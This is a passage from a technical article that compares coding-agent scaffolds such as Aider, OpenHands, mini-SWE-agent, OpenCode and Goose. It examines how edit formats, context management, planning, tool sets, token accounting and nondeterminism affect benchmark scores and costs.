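Package names don't reliably identify the software either. In *The OpenHands CLI*, Neubig told users to install the command-line tool as `openhands-ai`. The OpenHands page for that package now describes Agent Canvas, and the command-line tool has moved to `openhands`. Both packages have had a version 1.11.0.

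Agent Canvas can also run Claude Code or Codex instead of the OpenHands agent, so a result obtained "in OpenHands" could come from another scaffold. Its default model can change with a release, too. Kimi K3 became the default for new conversations on August 17, according to OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.14.0* (2026).

The SDK version is the most informative of these numbers for a benchmark, but the agent's default tools can change between SDK versions. V0 gained a "thinking" tool in early 2025, and the SDK changes in Enterprise 0.103.0 made it optional, so an agent built with the defaults no longer has it.

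## How does Aider work, and why is it hard to place beside the other two?

Aider is older than SWE-agent and OpenHands. Its creator, Paul Gauthier, started the GitHub repository on May 9, 2023, according to Brevis Research's *Aider*. It also serves a different purpose, pair programming. The user asks for a change in the terminal and sees the edit as the model writes it. The model writes its edits as ordinary text, and Aider applies them to the files and commits the result to git, which stores the project's history, so the user can easily undo it.

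To fix the `average` bug, a user starts Aider in the project's folder and types the request. The model replies that `stats.py` probably needs editing. Aider detects the file name and asks whether to add the file to the chat. If the user agrees, Aider sends the model the full text of the file, and the model replies with an edit. Aider applies the edit, runs a linter and offers to send any errors back to the model. If the user has given it a test command, Aider also runs the tests and offers to send back any failures.

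In SWE-agent and OpenHands, the model chooses every action. Aider's sequence of editing, linting and testing is mostly fixed, and the user decides what happens in between. A post about a benchmark run describes Aider as "interactive, not agentic" (Aider, 2024). At that time, the model could not search the web or run code on its own.

### The repository map

The model can only request `stats.py` if its input shows that the file exists and roughly what it contains, so Aider sends a repository map with each prompt. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) describes the map as a list of files with their most important classes and functions, including the arguments each function takes. The map leaves out most of the code in those files because the full code of even a medium-sized project would not fit in the context window.

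Aider uses a parser called tree-sitter to turn each source file into a syntax tree, which shows where the file defines and uses names. It combines the trees into a graph in which each file is a node, and an edge connects a file that uses a name to the file that defines it. According to the documentation of repo-mapper, a program derived from Aider's code, Aider ranks the files with personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed for web pages. This ranking favours files that the code already in the chat depends on.

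Suppose the crash appeared in a class report, so the user has added `report.py` to the chat. The project has three other files:

| File | Uses names defined in | Rank |
|---|---|---:|
| `report.py` (in the chat) | `stats.py` three times, `loader.py` once | 0.49 |
| `stats.py` | – | 0.40 |
| `loader.py` | `stats.py` once | 0.10 |
| `cli.py` | `report.py` once | 0.00 |

To get these ranks, imagine a reader who starts in `report.py`. At each move, the reader follows a random reference with a probability of 85% and otherwise returns to `report.py`. From a file with no references, the reader always returns. A file's rank is the share of time the reader spends there. If R is the rank of `report.py`, then `loader.py` gets 0.85 × ¼ × R, and `stats.py` gets 0.85 × (¾ × R + the rank of `loader.py`). The ranks must add up to 1, which gives the values in the table. This is simplified because Aider also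 adjusts the weights. For example, it began to favour files whose paths match names mentioned in the chat in version 0.80.0.

The model already has `report.py` in full, so the map covers the other files. The map's default budget is 1,000 tokens. If the outlines of `stats.py`, `loader.py` and `cli.py` take 700, 250 and 300 tokens, the first two fit and the third doesn't. The map then shows that `average` is in `stats.py`. Because the ranking follows references in one direction only, the map omits `cli.py`, even though a change to `report.py` could break that file.

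### Edit formats

Aider's system prompt tells the model to write its edits in a particular text format. A guide by 0bserver07 lists the formats and the models they suit:

| Format | What the model writes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `whole` | The complete new version of each changed file | Lesser-known models |
| `diff` | Blocks of text to find and their replacements | Many popular models |
| `diff-fenced` | The same blocks, with the file path in a different position | Gemini models |
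| `udiff` | A simplified unified diff, the format git uses to display changes | GPT-4 Turbo |
| `editor-diff`, `editor-whole` | Shorter variants of `diff` and `whole` | Architect mode |

In architect mode, one model plans the change and a second, the editor, writes it out in one of the last two formats.

The `whole` format is the easiest for a model, but Aider's *Editing format* warns that it uses many tokens and limits the size of the files a model can edit. In the `diff` format, the repair of `average` looks like this:

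```
stats.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
=======
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider looks for the upper text in the file and puts the lower text in its place. The edit fails if the model misquotes the file. Suppose the function has a comment between its two lines:

```
def average(numbers):
    # used by report.py
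    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

If the model searches for the first and last lines as if they were adjacent, the text doesn't match anything in the file, and Aider can't place the edit even if the intended repair is correct. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* lists missing comments among the common mistakes in unified diffs, which Aider also applies by searching and replacing. When the exact match fails, Aider tries looser ones, such as ignoring a uniform shift in indentation or splitting a large change into smaller ones. Switching off this flexibility increased editing errors ninefold. If nothing matches, Aider has to prompt the model for a corrected edit, which requires another call and sometimes fails even after several retries.

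An edit's search text can also match more than one place in a file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known corrections into search-and-replace blocks without using a model, which could have introduced mistakes. Of these, 11 failed, all because the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the first occurrence. Standard unified diffs avoided this problem with line numbers. Aider leaves line numbers out of its version of the diff format because GPT-4 handled them badly, so it asks the model to rewrite whole functions, which makes an accidental match less likely.

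The choice of edit format can greatly affect the score. In late 2023, Gauthier gave GPT-4 Turbo 89 tasks that involved moving a method out of a large class. It scored 20% with search-and-replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs. With the blocks, it more often left a comment such as "add logic here" in place of the code. The tests checked only roughly whether the code had moved intact, and this habit may be specific to models of that period. Still, changing the edit format alone tripled the score, which is a good reason not to treat a score in Aider as a measure of the model alone.

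Weaker models have more trouble with the compact formats. According to *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), Aider's benchmarks show that diff formats save tokens but produce more edits that Aider can't apply, especially with weaker models. *Lita* (2025), which introduces a deliberately lightweight scaffold of the same name, also found that stronger models followed the diff format more reliably in every scaffold it tested.

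### The polyglot benchmark

Aider's best-known benchmark began as a way to choose between edit formats. The first version used 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program. Once the best scores passed 80%, Gauthier replaced it in December 2024 with a "polyglot" version of 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. He kept exercises that at most three of seven leading models had solved, so that top scores would start between 5% and 50%, according to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*.

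The prompt contains the exercise and names the files to change. If the tests fail, Aider shows the model the errors and gives it a second attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the main score is the share of exercises solved within two attempts. In SWE-bench, the agent never sees the results of the hidden tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) used the polyglot exercises with only one attempt and no test results, a setup it describes as more realistic. Its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

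A separate figure gives the share of exercises in which the model kept to its edit format. Steel.dev, which republishes the official leaderboard, lists these results among others:

| Model | Exercises passed | Well-formed edits | Cost of the run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, high effort | 88.0% | 91.6% | $29.08 |
| o3, high effort | 81.3% | 94.7% | $21.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), default thinking | 79.1% | 100% | $45.60 |
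| o3, high effort, with GPT-4.1 as editor | 78.2% | 100% | $17.55 |

GPT-5 has the best score and the worst formatting of the four. Adding GPT-4.1 as an editor removed o3's formatting errors and lowered the cost, but the pair passed about seven fewer exercises than o3 alone.

All of these scores are old. GPT-5's score dates from August 7, 2025, according to AI Stats' *aider polyglot*, and is still the highest on Steel.dev's copy of the board. The top ten entries there all use models from April to August 2025. Neither site gives the date of the board's last update, and Steel.dev warns that models released since Aider's last run may be missing. Some developers have since published their own results, and AI Stats lists a self-reported 80% for Seed 2.0 Pro from February 2026.

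The exercises also test only part of Aider, because the prompt already names the files and the model has little use for the repository map. The limit of two attempts probably favours Aider over scaffolds that leave the model to find and correct its own mistakes. When *Lita* compared scaffolds on this benchmark, Aider's fixed workflow prevented early mistakes and led to higher pass rates in the first two tests. Given more tests, strong models recovered from their early failures and solved nearly everything.

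### The SWE-bench run of 2024

In May 2024, Aider scored 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite, the best published result at the time. SWE-agent had scored 18.0%. SWE-bench has no user to approve a file or ask for another try, so Gauthier wrote an extra program to take the user's place. It pasted the issue into the chat as the first message and accepted every suggestion Aider made.

After each attempt, the program also checked whether Aider had applied all its edits without leaving lint errors or failures in the project's existing tests. Gauthier called such a solution "plausible". If an attempt was not plausible, the program restarted Aider from scratch, alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for up to six attempts. If all six failed the check, it submitted the one with the fewest editing and linting problems.

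| Attempt | Model | Patches submitted | Tasks resolved | Score so far |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 208 | 61 | 20.3% |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 49 | 10 | 23.7% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 20 | 3 | 24.7% |
| 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 2 | 25.3% |
| 5 | GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 26.0% |
| 6 | Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 1 | 26.3% |

The retries account for up to 18 of the 79 resolved tasks, or 6 percentage points. The true figure may be a little lower, because some repositories had lint or test errors before Aider edited them, so the program may have discarded a correct first attempt. Most of the gain seems to come from retrying rather than from the second model, since the same program with GPT-4o alone scored 25.0%.

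Gauthier reported the result as a single-attempt score because the retry program submitted only one patch per task and had no access to the hidden tests. This is correct under the benchmark's rules, and a developer might well use Aider in the same way. But the 26.3% came from Aider, two models and the retry program together. On the same 300 tasks, OpenHands with GPT-4o resolved 22.0%. Aider with GPT-4o resolved 20.3% on first attempts and 25.0% with retries, so which scaffold ranks higher depends on a program that is part of neither.

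### What a comparison with an autonomous scaffold measures

Researchers testing Aider at scale still have to replace the user. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) ran Aider 0.82.1 alongside OpenHands and Codex, using a script to confirm every action Aider suggested. The study also switched off the repository map, so its results are for Aider without one of its main features. *EnvX* (2025) gave Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent the same three models and ran Aider in its "standard workflow", a phrase that doesn't specify who or what answered Aider's questions.

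A comparison of this kind measures how well Aider's map, edit format and repair sequence work when every question Aider asks is answered yes. That is useful to someone who wants to run Aider unattended. It is a much weaker guide to how Aider performs with a developer, who can correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a bad patch. If the request is only to stop `average` crashing on an empty list, a developer can tell Aider to return 0, but a script that always agrees would also accept a patch that returns no value.

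The lack of a user probably hurts Aider most when it has to find the right file. In 70.3% of tasks in the 2024 run, Aider identified the file that the human developer had changed. In the rest, someone who knows the project could often have added the correct file. SWE-agent and OpenHands need this help less because their models can search the repository and open files until they find the fault.

To test Aider in the way its developer meant it to be used, researchers would have to give programmers the same tasks with each tool and measure their time and the quality of the code. SWE-bench resolve rates can't replace such a study.

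### Current release and maintenance

Aider's development has almost stopped. The latest release on PyPI, 0.86.2, is dated February 12, 2026. Pinggy's *Best Open Source CLI Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found in late August that the repository had received no commits since May 22 and that the project depended largely on one maintainer. In October, Beam's tracking page *Aider-AI/aider* classed the project as "dying". Some users have moved development to a fork, aider-ce (also called cecli), because updates to the original were so slow.

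The program still works, but its settings predate the current models. The package page, Aider's *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, still recommends Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025. Aider has preset edit formats for specific models, and a release can change them, as version 0.85.5 did when it enforced `diff` for GPT-5. Any other model gets `whole` by default, so a researcher who tests a 2026 model in Aider should set the format explicitly.

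## Which parts of a scaffold change the score, and which change the cost?

SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider differ in their tools, in how they shorten the history and in many other ways, so running them side by side can't show which feature made a difference. The 2024 ablation of SWE-agent removed features one at a time, but it covered only one scaffold and used a model that is now long out of date. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models and measured cost as well as score.

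They wrote a small scaffold with a fixed loop and three parts that can change: planning, tools and context management. They ran it with three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion), on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model on each benchmark, they tried each of five ways of managing context with each of four window sizes. They also switched off planning in one setting and removed the specialised tools in another. That makes 22 settings for each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, or 176 in all. They ran each task once per setting.

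### Context management

All the strategies that shorten the history keep the system prompt, the task and the most recent steps word for word. The five strategies treat the steps in between differently:

- With no management, the scaffold keeps everything, and the attempt ends with an error when the history outgrows the window.
- Elision replaces old tool output with a one-line stub that gives its length.
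- Elision with recall also saves the original output, and the model can call a tool to get it back.
- Summarisation has the model condense the oldest steps into a running summary.
- The staged strategy elides, with recall, once the history fills 60% of the usable window, and summarises only if it still exceeds 85%.

Three of these resemble designs from earlier sections. By default, mini-SWE-agent doesn't manage its history, SWE-agent elides old results, and the OpenHands condenser summarises.

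These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified with the smallest and largest windows:

| Model | 32k window, no management | 32k, staged | 128k window, no management | 128k, staged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

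In the 32k window, 78.7% of the attempts without context management ran out of space, compared with none of the attempts with it. Most of those that ran out did so while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. Averaged over the models and the four management strategies, context management added 35.7 points at 32k, 15.9 at 64k, 5.5 at 96k and 2.7 at 128k. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

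Without management, the largest Nemotron model came last in the small window, behind a model with about a twentieth of its parameters. The small window probably hurt it most because it takes more steps per attempt. In the 128k window, its median unmanaged attempt took 70 steps, compared with 39 for the 30B model. A comparison made only in the small window without management would have ranked the Nemotron family almost backwards.

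Overflowing the context window doesn't always turn a success into a failure, because long attempts are often failing already. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Eleven attempts overflowed a context window of 131,000 tokens, but Claude Code and OpenCode, which both shorten the history, solved only three of those tasks between them.

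The choice among the four managed strategies affected cost more than score. For Nemotron-3 550B on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per task over the four window sizes was $2.38 with elision, $2.46 with elision and recall, $1.97 with summarisation and $1.88 with the staged strategy. The staged strategy was the cheapest in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. Fan and colleagues explain that early elision often frees enough space to avoid a summary, which requires an extra model call.

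In the 32k window, an attempt by the 550B model cost $0.26 without context management and $1.45 with staged management. The unmanaged attempts were cheaper only because so many ended early. Divided by the resolve rates, these costs come to about $4.06 per solved task without management and $2.61 with it.

For these dollar figures, Fan and colleagues list one input price per model, with no lower price for cached input. After a scaffold shortens the history, less of it matches the provider's cache, so a large discount for cached input might erase the staged strategy's small advantage.

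Recall was nearly useless. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in 3. In more than half of the settings that offered the recall tool, models never called it. They can also follow the stub's suggestion to reread the file or rerun the command, which requires no special tool. The 30B model on Terminal-Bench in the 32k window used recall most, at 4.3 calls per task, and scored 3.4 points lower than without it.

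### Planning and tools

With planning on, the model keeps a to-do list. The scaffold prompts the model to write the list before any other action and shows the current version at every step, without adding old versions to the history. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with the staged strategy and a 128k window. Each entry below gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task.

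| Model and benchmark | Planning and all tools | No planning | Bash only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30B, SWE-bench Verified | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| 120B, SWE-bench Verified | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| 550B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral, SWE-bench Verified | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
| 30B, Terminal-Bench | 13.5%, $0.14 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
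| 120B, Terminal-Bench | 28.1%, $0.28 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| 550B, Terminal-Bench | 44.9%, $2.43 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | 37.1%, $2.22 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

Planning nearly doubled the 30B model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Without a plan, the model tended to stop early. Its median attempt lasted five steps, and 68.6% of its attempts ended without an edit, compared with 40 steps and 27.8% with a plan. The extra work made each attempt more expensive.

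For the 550B model and Mistral, planning cut the cost on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, mainly because the models spent fewer steps rechecking repairs they had already made. Their scores fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. At this window size, the four managed context strategies barely changed how the agents behaved, yet one model's score varied by up to 2.4 points between them. For the 120B model, planning raised the cost on one benchmark, lowered it on the other, and improved the score on neither.

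The full set of tools includes bash and separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files. Removing everything except bash raised the 550B model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6 points, a statistically significant gain, and cut its cost by about half. The model did more with each command. The median size of its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54, and it re-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

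The 30B model lost 15.0 points on SWE-bench Verified because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only attempts ended with such calls. It may therefore have failed mainly because it couldn't stop making the tool calls it had learned in training, rather than because it used bash poorly.

With only bash, Mistral scored 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, where 32.8% of its attempts ended without an edit. It scored 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, but that gain is only six of the 89 tasks and is not statistically significant. Even with every tool available, Mistral used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

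Fan and colleagues conclude that bash alone saves money for models that are good at it, but their table doesn't support their claim that this is true "especially on command-line-centric tasks". Bash alone cut the 550B model's cost by 52% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 30% on Terminal-Bench, where Mistral's cost went up. Removing the tools also removed an automatic check for errors after each edit and a rule that the model must read a file before changing it, so the experiment compares two interfaces that differ in more than the number of tools.

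The choice of tools seems to matter even less for a stronger model in a commercial scaffold. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and ran the 45 hardest tasks twice. It solved 36 and 37 of them, compared with 36, 35 and 35 in three ordinary runs. With the editing tools but no shell, it solved 34. The two runs without editing tools averaged $1.42 and $1.63 per task, compared with $1.51 to $1.83 for the ordinary runs, so Bash alone didn't halve the cost here, either.

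### How the lightest scaffold can use the most tokens

A scaffold resends the preamble and the history at every step, so n steps use nP + d · n(n − 1)/2 input tokens, where P is the number of tokens in the preamble and d is the number each step adds to the history. Doubling the number of steps doubles the preamble tokens but roughly quadruples the history tokens. A scaffold with a short preamble can easily lose its advantage in input tokens by taking more steps.

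Liu and Han measured the quantities in this formula for three scaffolds. The table applies the formula to their average step counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks and leaves out the issue text, which is about 550 tokens long.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preamble, P | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| New history per step, d | 1,308 | 1,037 | 1,116 |
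| Steps, n | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Tokens from the preamble | 1.7 million | 0.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Tokens from the history | 7.0 million | 10.2 million | 4.3 million |
| Total input | 8.7 million | 10.3 million | 4.9 million |

mini-SWE-agent has by far the shortest preamble and adds the least at each step, but it sends the most tokens because it takes 37 more steps than Claude Code. This result doesn't depend on the exact growth rates. If both scaffolds added the same amount per step, mini-SWE-agent would send more than Claude Code as soon as that amount passed about 360 tokens.

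The formula is better for comparing scaffolds than for predicting a bill. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the same tasks, it gives 5.1 million tokens for Claude Code, 2.2 million for mini-SWE-agent and 1.4 million for OpenCode. The measured averages were 6.6, 3.7 and 1.9 million. The formula ranks the scaffolds correctly but underestimates the totals, largely because attempts differ in length. Together, one attempt of 50 steps and one of 150 resend about 25% more history than two attempts of 100.

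The same arithmetic helps explain Fan and colleagues' savings. With bash alone, the 550B model's median attempt on SWE-bench Verified fell from 74 steps to 55, a reduction of a quarter that cuts the history term by 45%. Planning shortened the median attempt from 108 steps to 74 but saved less than the formula predicts, probably because context management had already limited the longest histories.

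### What cached input does to the price

Almost all of these tokens are repeats, and most providers charge less for them, though the discount varies. According to Liu and Han, DeepSeek charges 3.3% of the full input price for a cached token, and the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7%.

In the mini-SWE-agent column above, only about 146,000 of the 10.3 million tokens are new. If the provider serves the rest from its cache, the input costs the same as 0.48 million full-price tokens at DeepSeek's rate and 3.1 million at the other vendor's. Claude Code's input costs the same as 0.43 million and 2.6 million full-price tokens at those two rates. DeepSeek's discount reduces mini-SWE-agent's excess over Claude Code from about 18% to 11%. Including output tokens narrows the difference further, and the measured cost per attempt was 1.02 yuan in mini-SWE-agent and 0.98 in Claude Code.

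An agent can be expensive even when a large share of its input is cached. OpenAI warns in its documentation that cached tokens still cost money and that repeated calls can process a large history. It recommends comparing the cost of completing the same task.

Liu and Han did that for five models, using each attempt's own counts of cached input, uncached input and output:

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
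|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest, first run | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest, rerun | ¥2.09 | ¥1.06 | ¥0.52 | 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest, first run | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest, rerun | ¥2.42 | ¥3.20 | ¥1.63 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hardest | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest | ¥0.31 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | 1.3 |
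| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 447 others | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more per attempt, on average, than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each of the three scaffolds was the most expensive with at least one model. OpenCode was the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash and the most expensive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, so a price advantage measured with one model doesn't carry over to another. The scaffolds ranked in the same order in the reruns, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences.

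GLM-5.3-Flash took a similar number of steps in Claude Code (88) and mini-SWE-agent (80), but Claude Code sent 75,000 tokens per step, compared with 46,000 for mini-SWE-agent. Part of the difference is Claude Code's preamble. Most of the rest seems to be the model's own reasoning, which Claude Code apparently keeps in the history. Liu and Han inferred this from the token totals and could not observe it directly. Tool output doesn't explain the difference, because the average result was about the same size in all the scaffolds. OpenCode was cheapest mainly because it needed only 55 steps.

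Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance. But each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code, at 4.28 yuan compared with 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

### Does one scaffold really use 40 times as many tokens?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Vats and Golev ran the OpenHands SDK, OpenCode and Goose, another open-source scaffold, with the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Each of the six scaffold-model pairs attempted the same 50 tasks once, all from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate set of command-line tasks released by Alibaba. With the same model, the scaffolds' resolve rates differed by at most eight points. Vats and Golev calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all the tokens an agent used, including those from failed attempts, by the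 number of tasks it solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Average turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 | 18.0 / 25.3 |
| OpenHands SDK | 841,201 | 843,286 | 26.0 / 24.2 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 | 21.7 / 27.5 |

OpenCode used about 41 times as many tokens as Goose with Qwen and 42 times as many with MiniMax. Vats and Golev point out that Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns, whereas OpenCode had only the 15-minute time limit that applied to all three. (Each scaffold defines a turn differently, and one turn may include several model calls.) They argue that the difference in limits mattered little, because 88% of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen and 71% with MiniMax ended before 40 turns.

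The few long attempts can still contain a large share of the tokens, since the amount of resent history grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose the six long Qwen attempts lasted 60 turns each. The other 42 would then have to average about 16 turns to match the reported average. Stopping the long attempts at 40 turns would remove more than a third of all the resent history and reduce a 40-fold gap to about 25-fold, so the turn limit explains only a small part of the gap.

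The token counts are a more serious problem. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, and its token count works out at about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. Goose could hardly send its preamble and history to the model in 750 tokens. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone, and Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds a system prompt with a four-part guide to working in the terminal. They also describe Goose as a heavyweight scaffold that loads a list of the project's files in advance.

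Goose's total may therefore not include every call. Goose's database has separate columns for a token total and an "accumulated" total, according to the guide to ccusage, a program that reads agents' usage records. Vats and Golev used a single total that Goose reports, but they don't say which. If 13,500 tokens were only the size of the final call, the sum over 18 turns would be between about 122,000 and 243,000, depending on how much of each call was preamble. OpenCode would then use only two to five times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

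The token counts for OpenCode and OpenHands, the other side of the comparison, may be too high. Vats and Golev added up prompt, completion and cached tokens from logs in ATIF, a common format for recording trajectories. The prompt total in this format already includes cached tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Final Metrics*. In an example from Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, calls with 520 and 600 prompt tokens, 200 of them cached, have a prompt total of 1,120. Adding the cached tokens again would nearly double the count for an agent whose input mostly comes from the cache. But the logs might not follow the format, because providers differ on whether their input counts include cached tokens, according to Strands Agents' *Usage*.

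Neither error is certain, but together they could reduce the gap to little more than twofold. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose doesn't separate input from output, but they consider the 40-fold ratio reliable because Goose does report a total. The ratio could still be wrong if that total leaves out calls. Their confidence intervals don't account for counting errors, since resampling the tasks repeats any such error in every sample.

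Using 40 times the tokens wouldn't necessarily mean spending 40 times as much, even if the counts were right, because cached input is billed at a small fraction of the full price. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more credible because both counts come from the same kind of log. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times with MiniMax, though the confidence intervals overlap.

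Vats and Golev attribute the gap partly to OpenCode's idle turns, in which the agent neither changes a file nor runs a new command. OpenCode averaged about two idle turns per task, while Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3. At OpenCode's average of 26,000 tokens per turn, two idle turns account for about 9% of its tokens, far too little to explain the gap.

### Failures that repeat across models

The study also classified every failed attempt, and each scaffold's pattern was similar with both models:

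| How the attempt failed (Qwen / MiniMax) | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands SDK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopped without declaring the task finished | 20 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 3 / 1 |
| Declared it finished, but the tests failed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 |
| Reached the time limit | 3 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Reached the turn limit | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Crashed or lost to a technical fault | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 8 |

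Vats and Golev read these patterns as differences in character. In their account, Goose stops honestly when it is stuck, OpenHands accepts plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode commits only to solutions that pass the tests. A user could therefore trust OpenCode's successes more.

The counts don't justify that advice. An attempt falls into the second row only if the scaffold recorded an explicit signal that the task was finished. Many scaffolds stop when the model replies without a tool call, as in the `average` example. If Goose and OpenCode work this way, the first row includes both attempts where the agent gave up and attempts where it treated a wrong solution as correct. Any of OpenCode's 31 failures in that row could then be the latter. OpenCode also had no turn limit, so its zeros for reaching that limit were guaranteed.

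There is clearer evidence of a difference in how often the scaffolds reached their turn limits. OpenHands used all 40 of its turns in eight attempts with Qwen and nine with MiniMax. (The table shows only six for each model because it lists attempts that also ended in an error as crashes.) Goose had the same limit, and the table shows that limit being reached in one attempt with Qwen and eight with MiniMax. A higher limit might therefore help OpenHands with either model, but Goose mainly with MiniMax.

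## How much does a score move when nothing has been changed?

Most of the differences reported so far come from one run of each agent. An agent that repeats the same tasks with the same settings usually gets a different score. A score difference between two scaffolds therefore means little without a measure of this variation.

### Where the variation comes from

For each token of its reply, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, identify this draw as the clearest source of variation inside the model call. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. Lower temperatures favour high-scoring tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score. None of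 the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested sends a temperature, so the agents ran with the provider's default.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a long sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

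The order changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs on the graphics processor (GPU) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on who else is using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this changing load the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers.

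A rounding error only matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The researchers ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, but was the same on all of them with 32-bit arithmetic.

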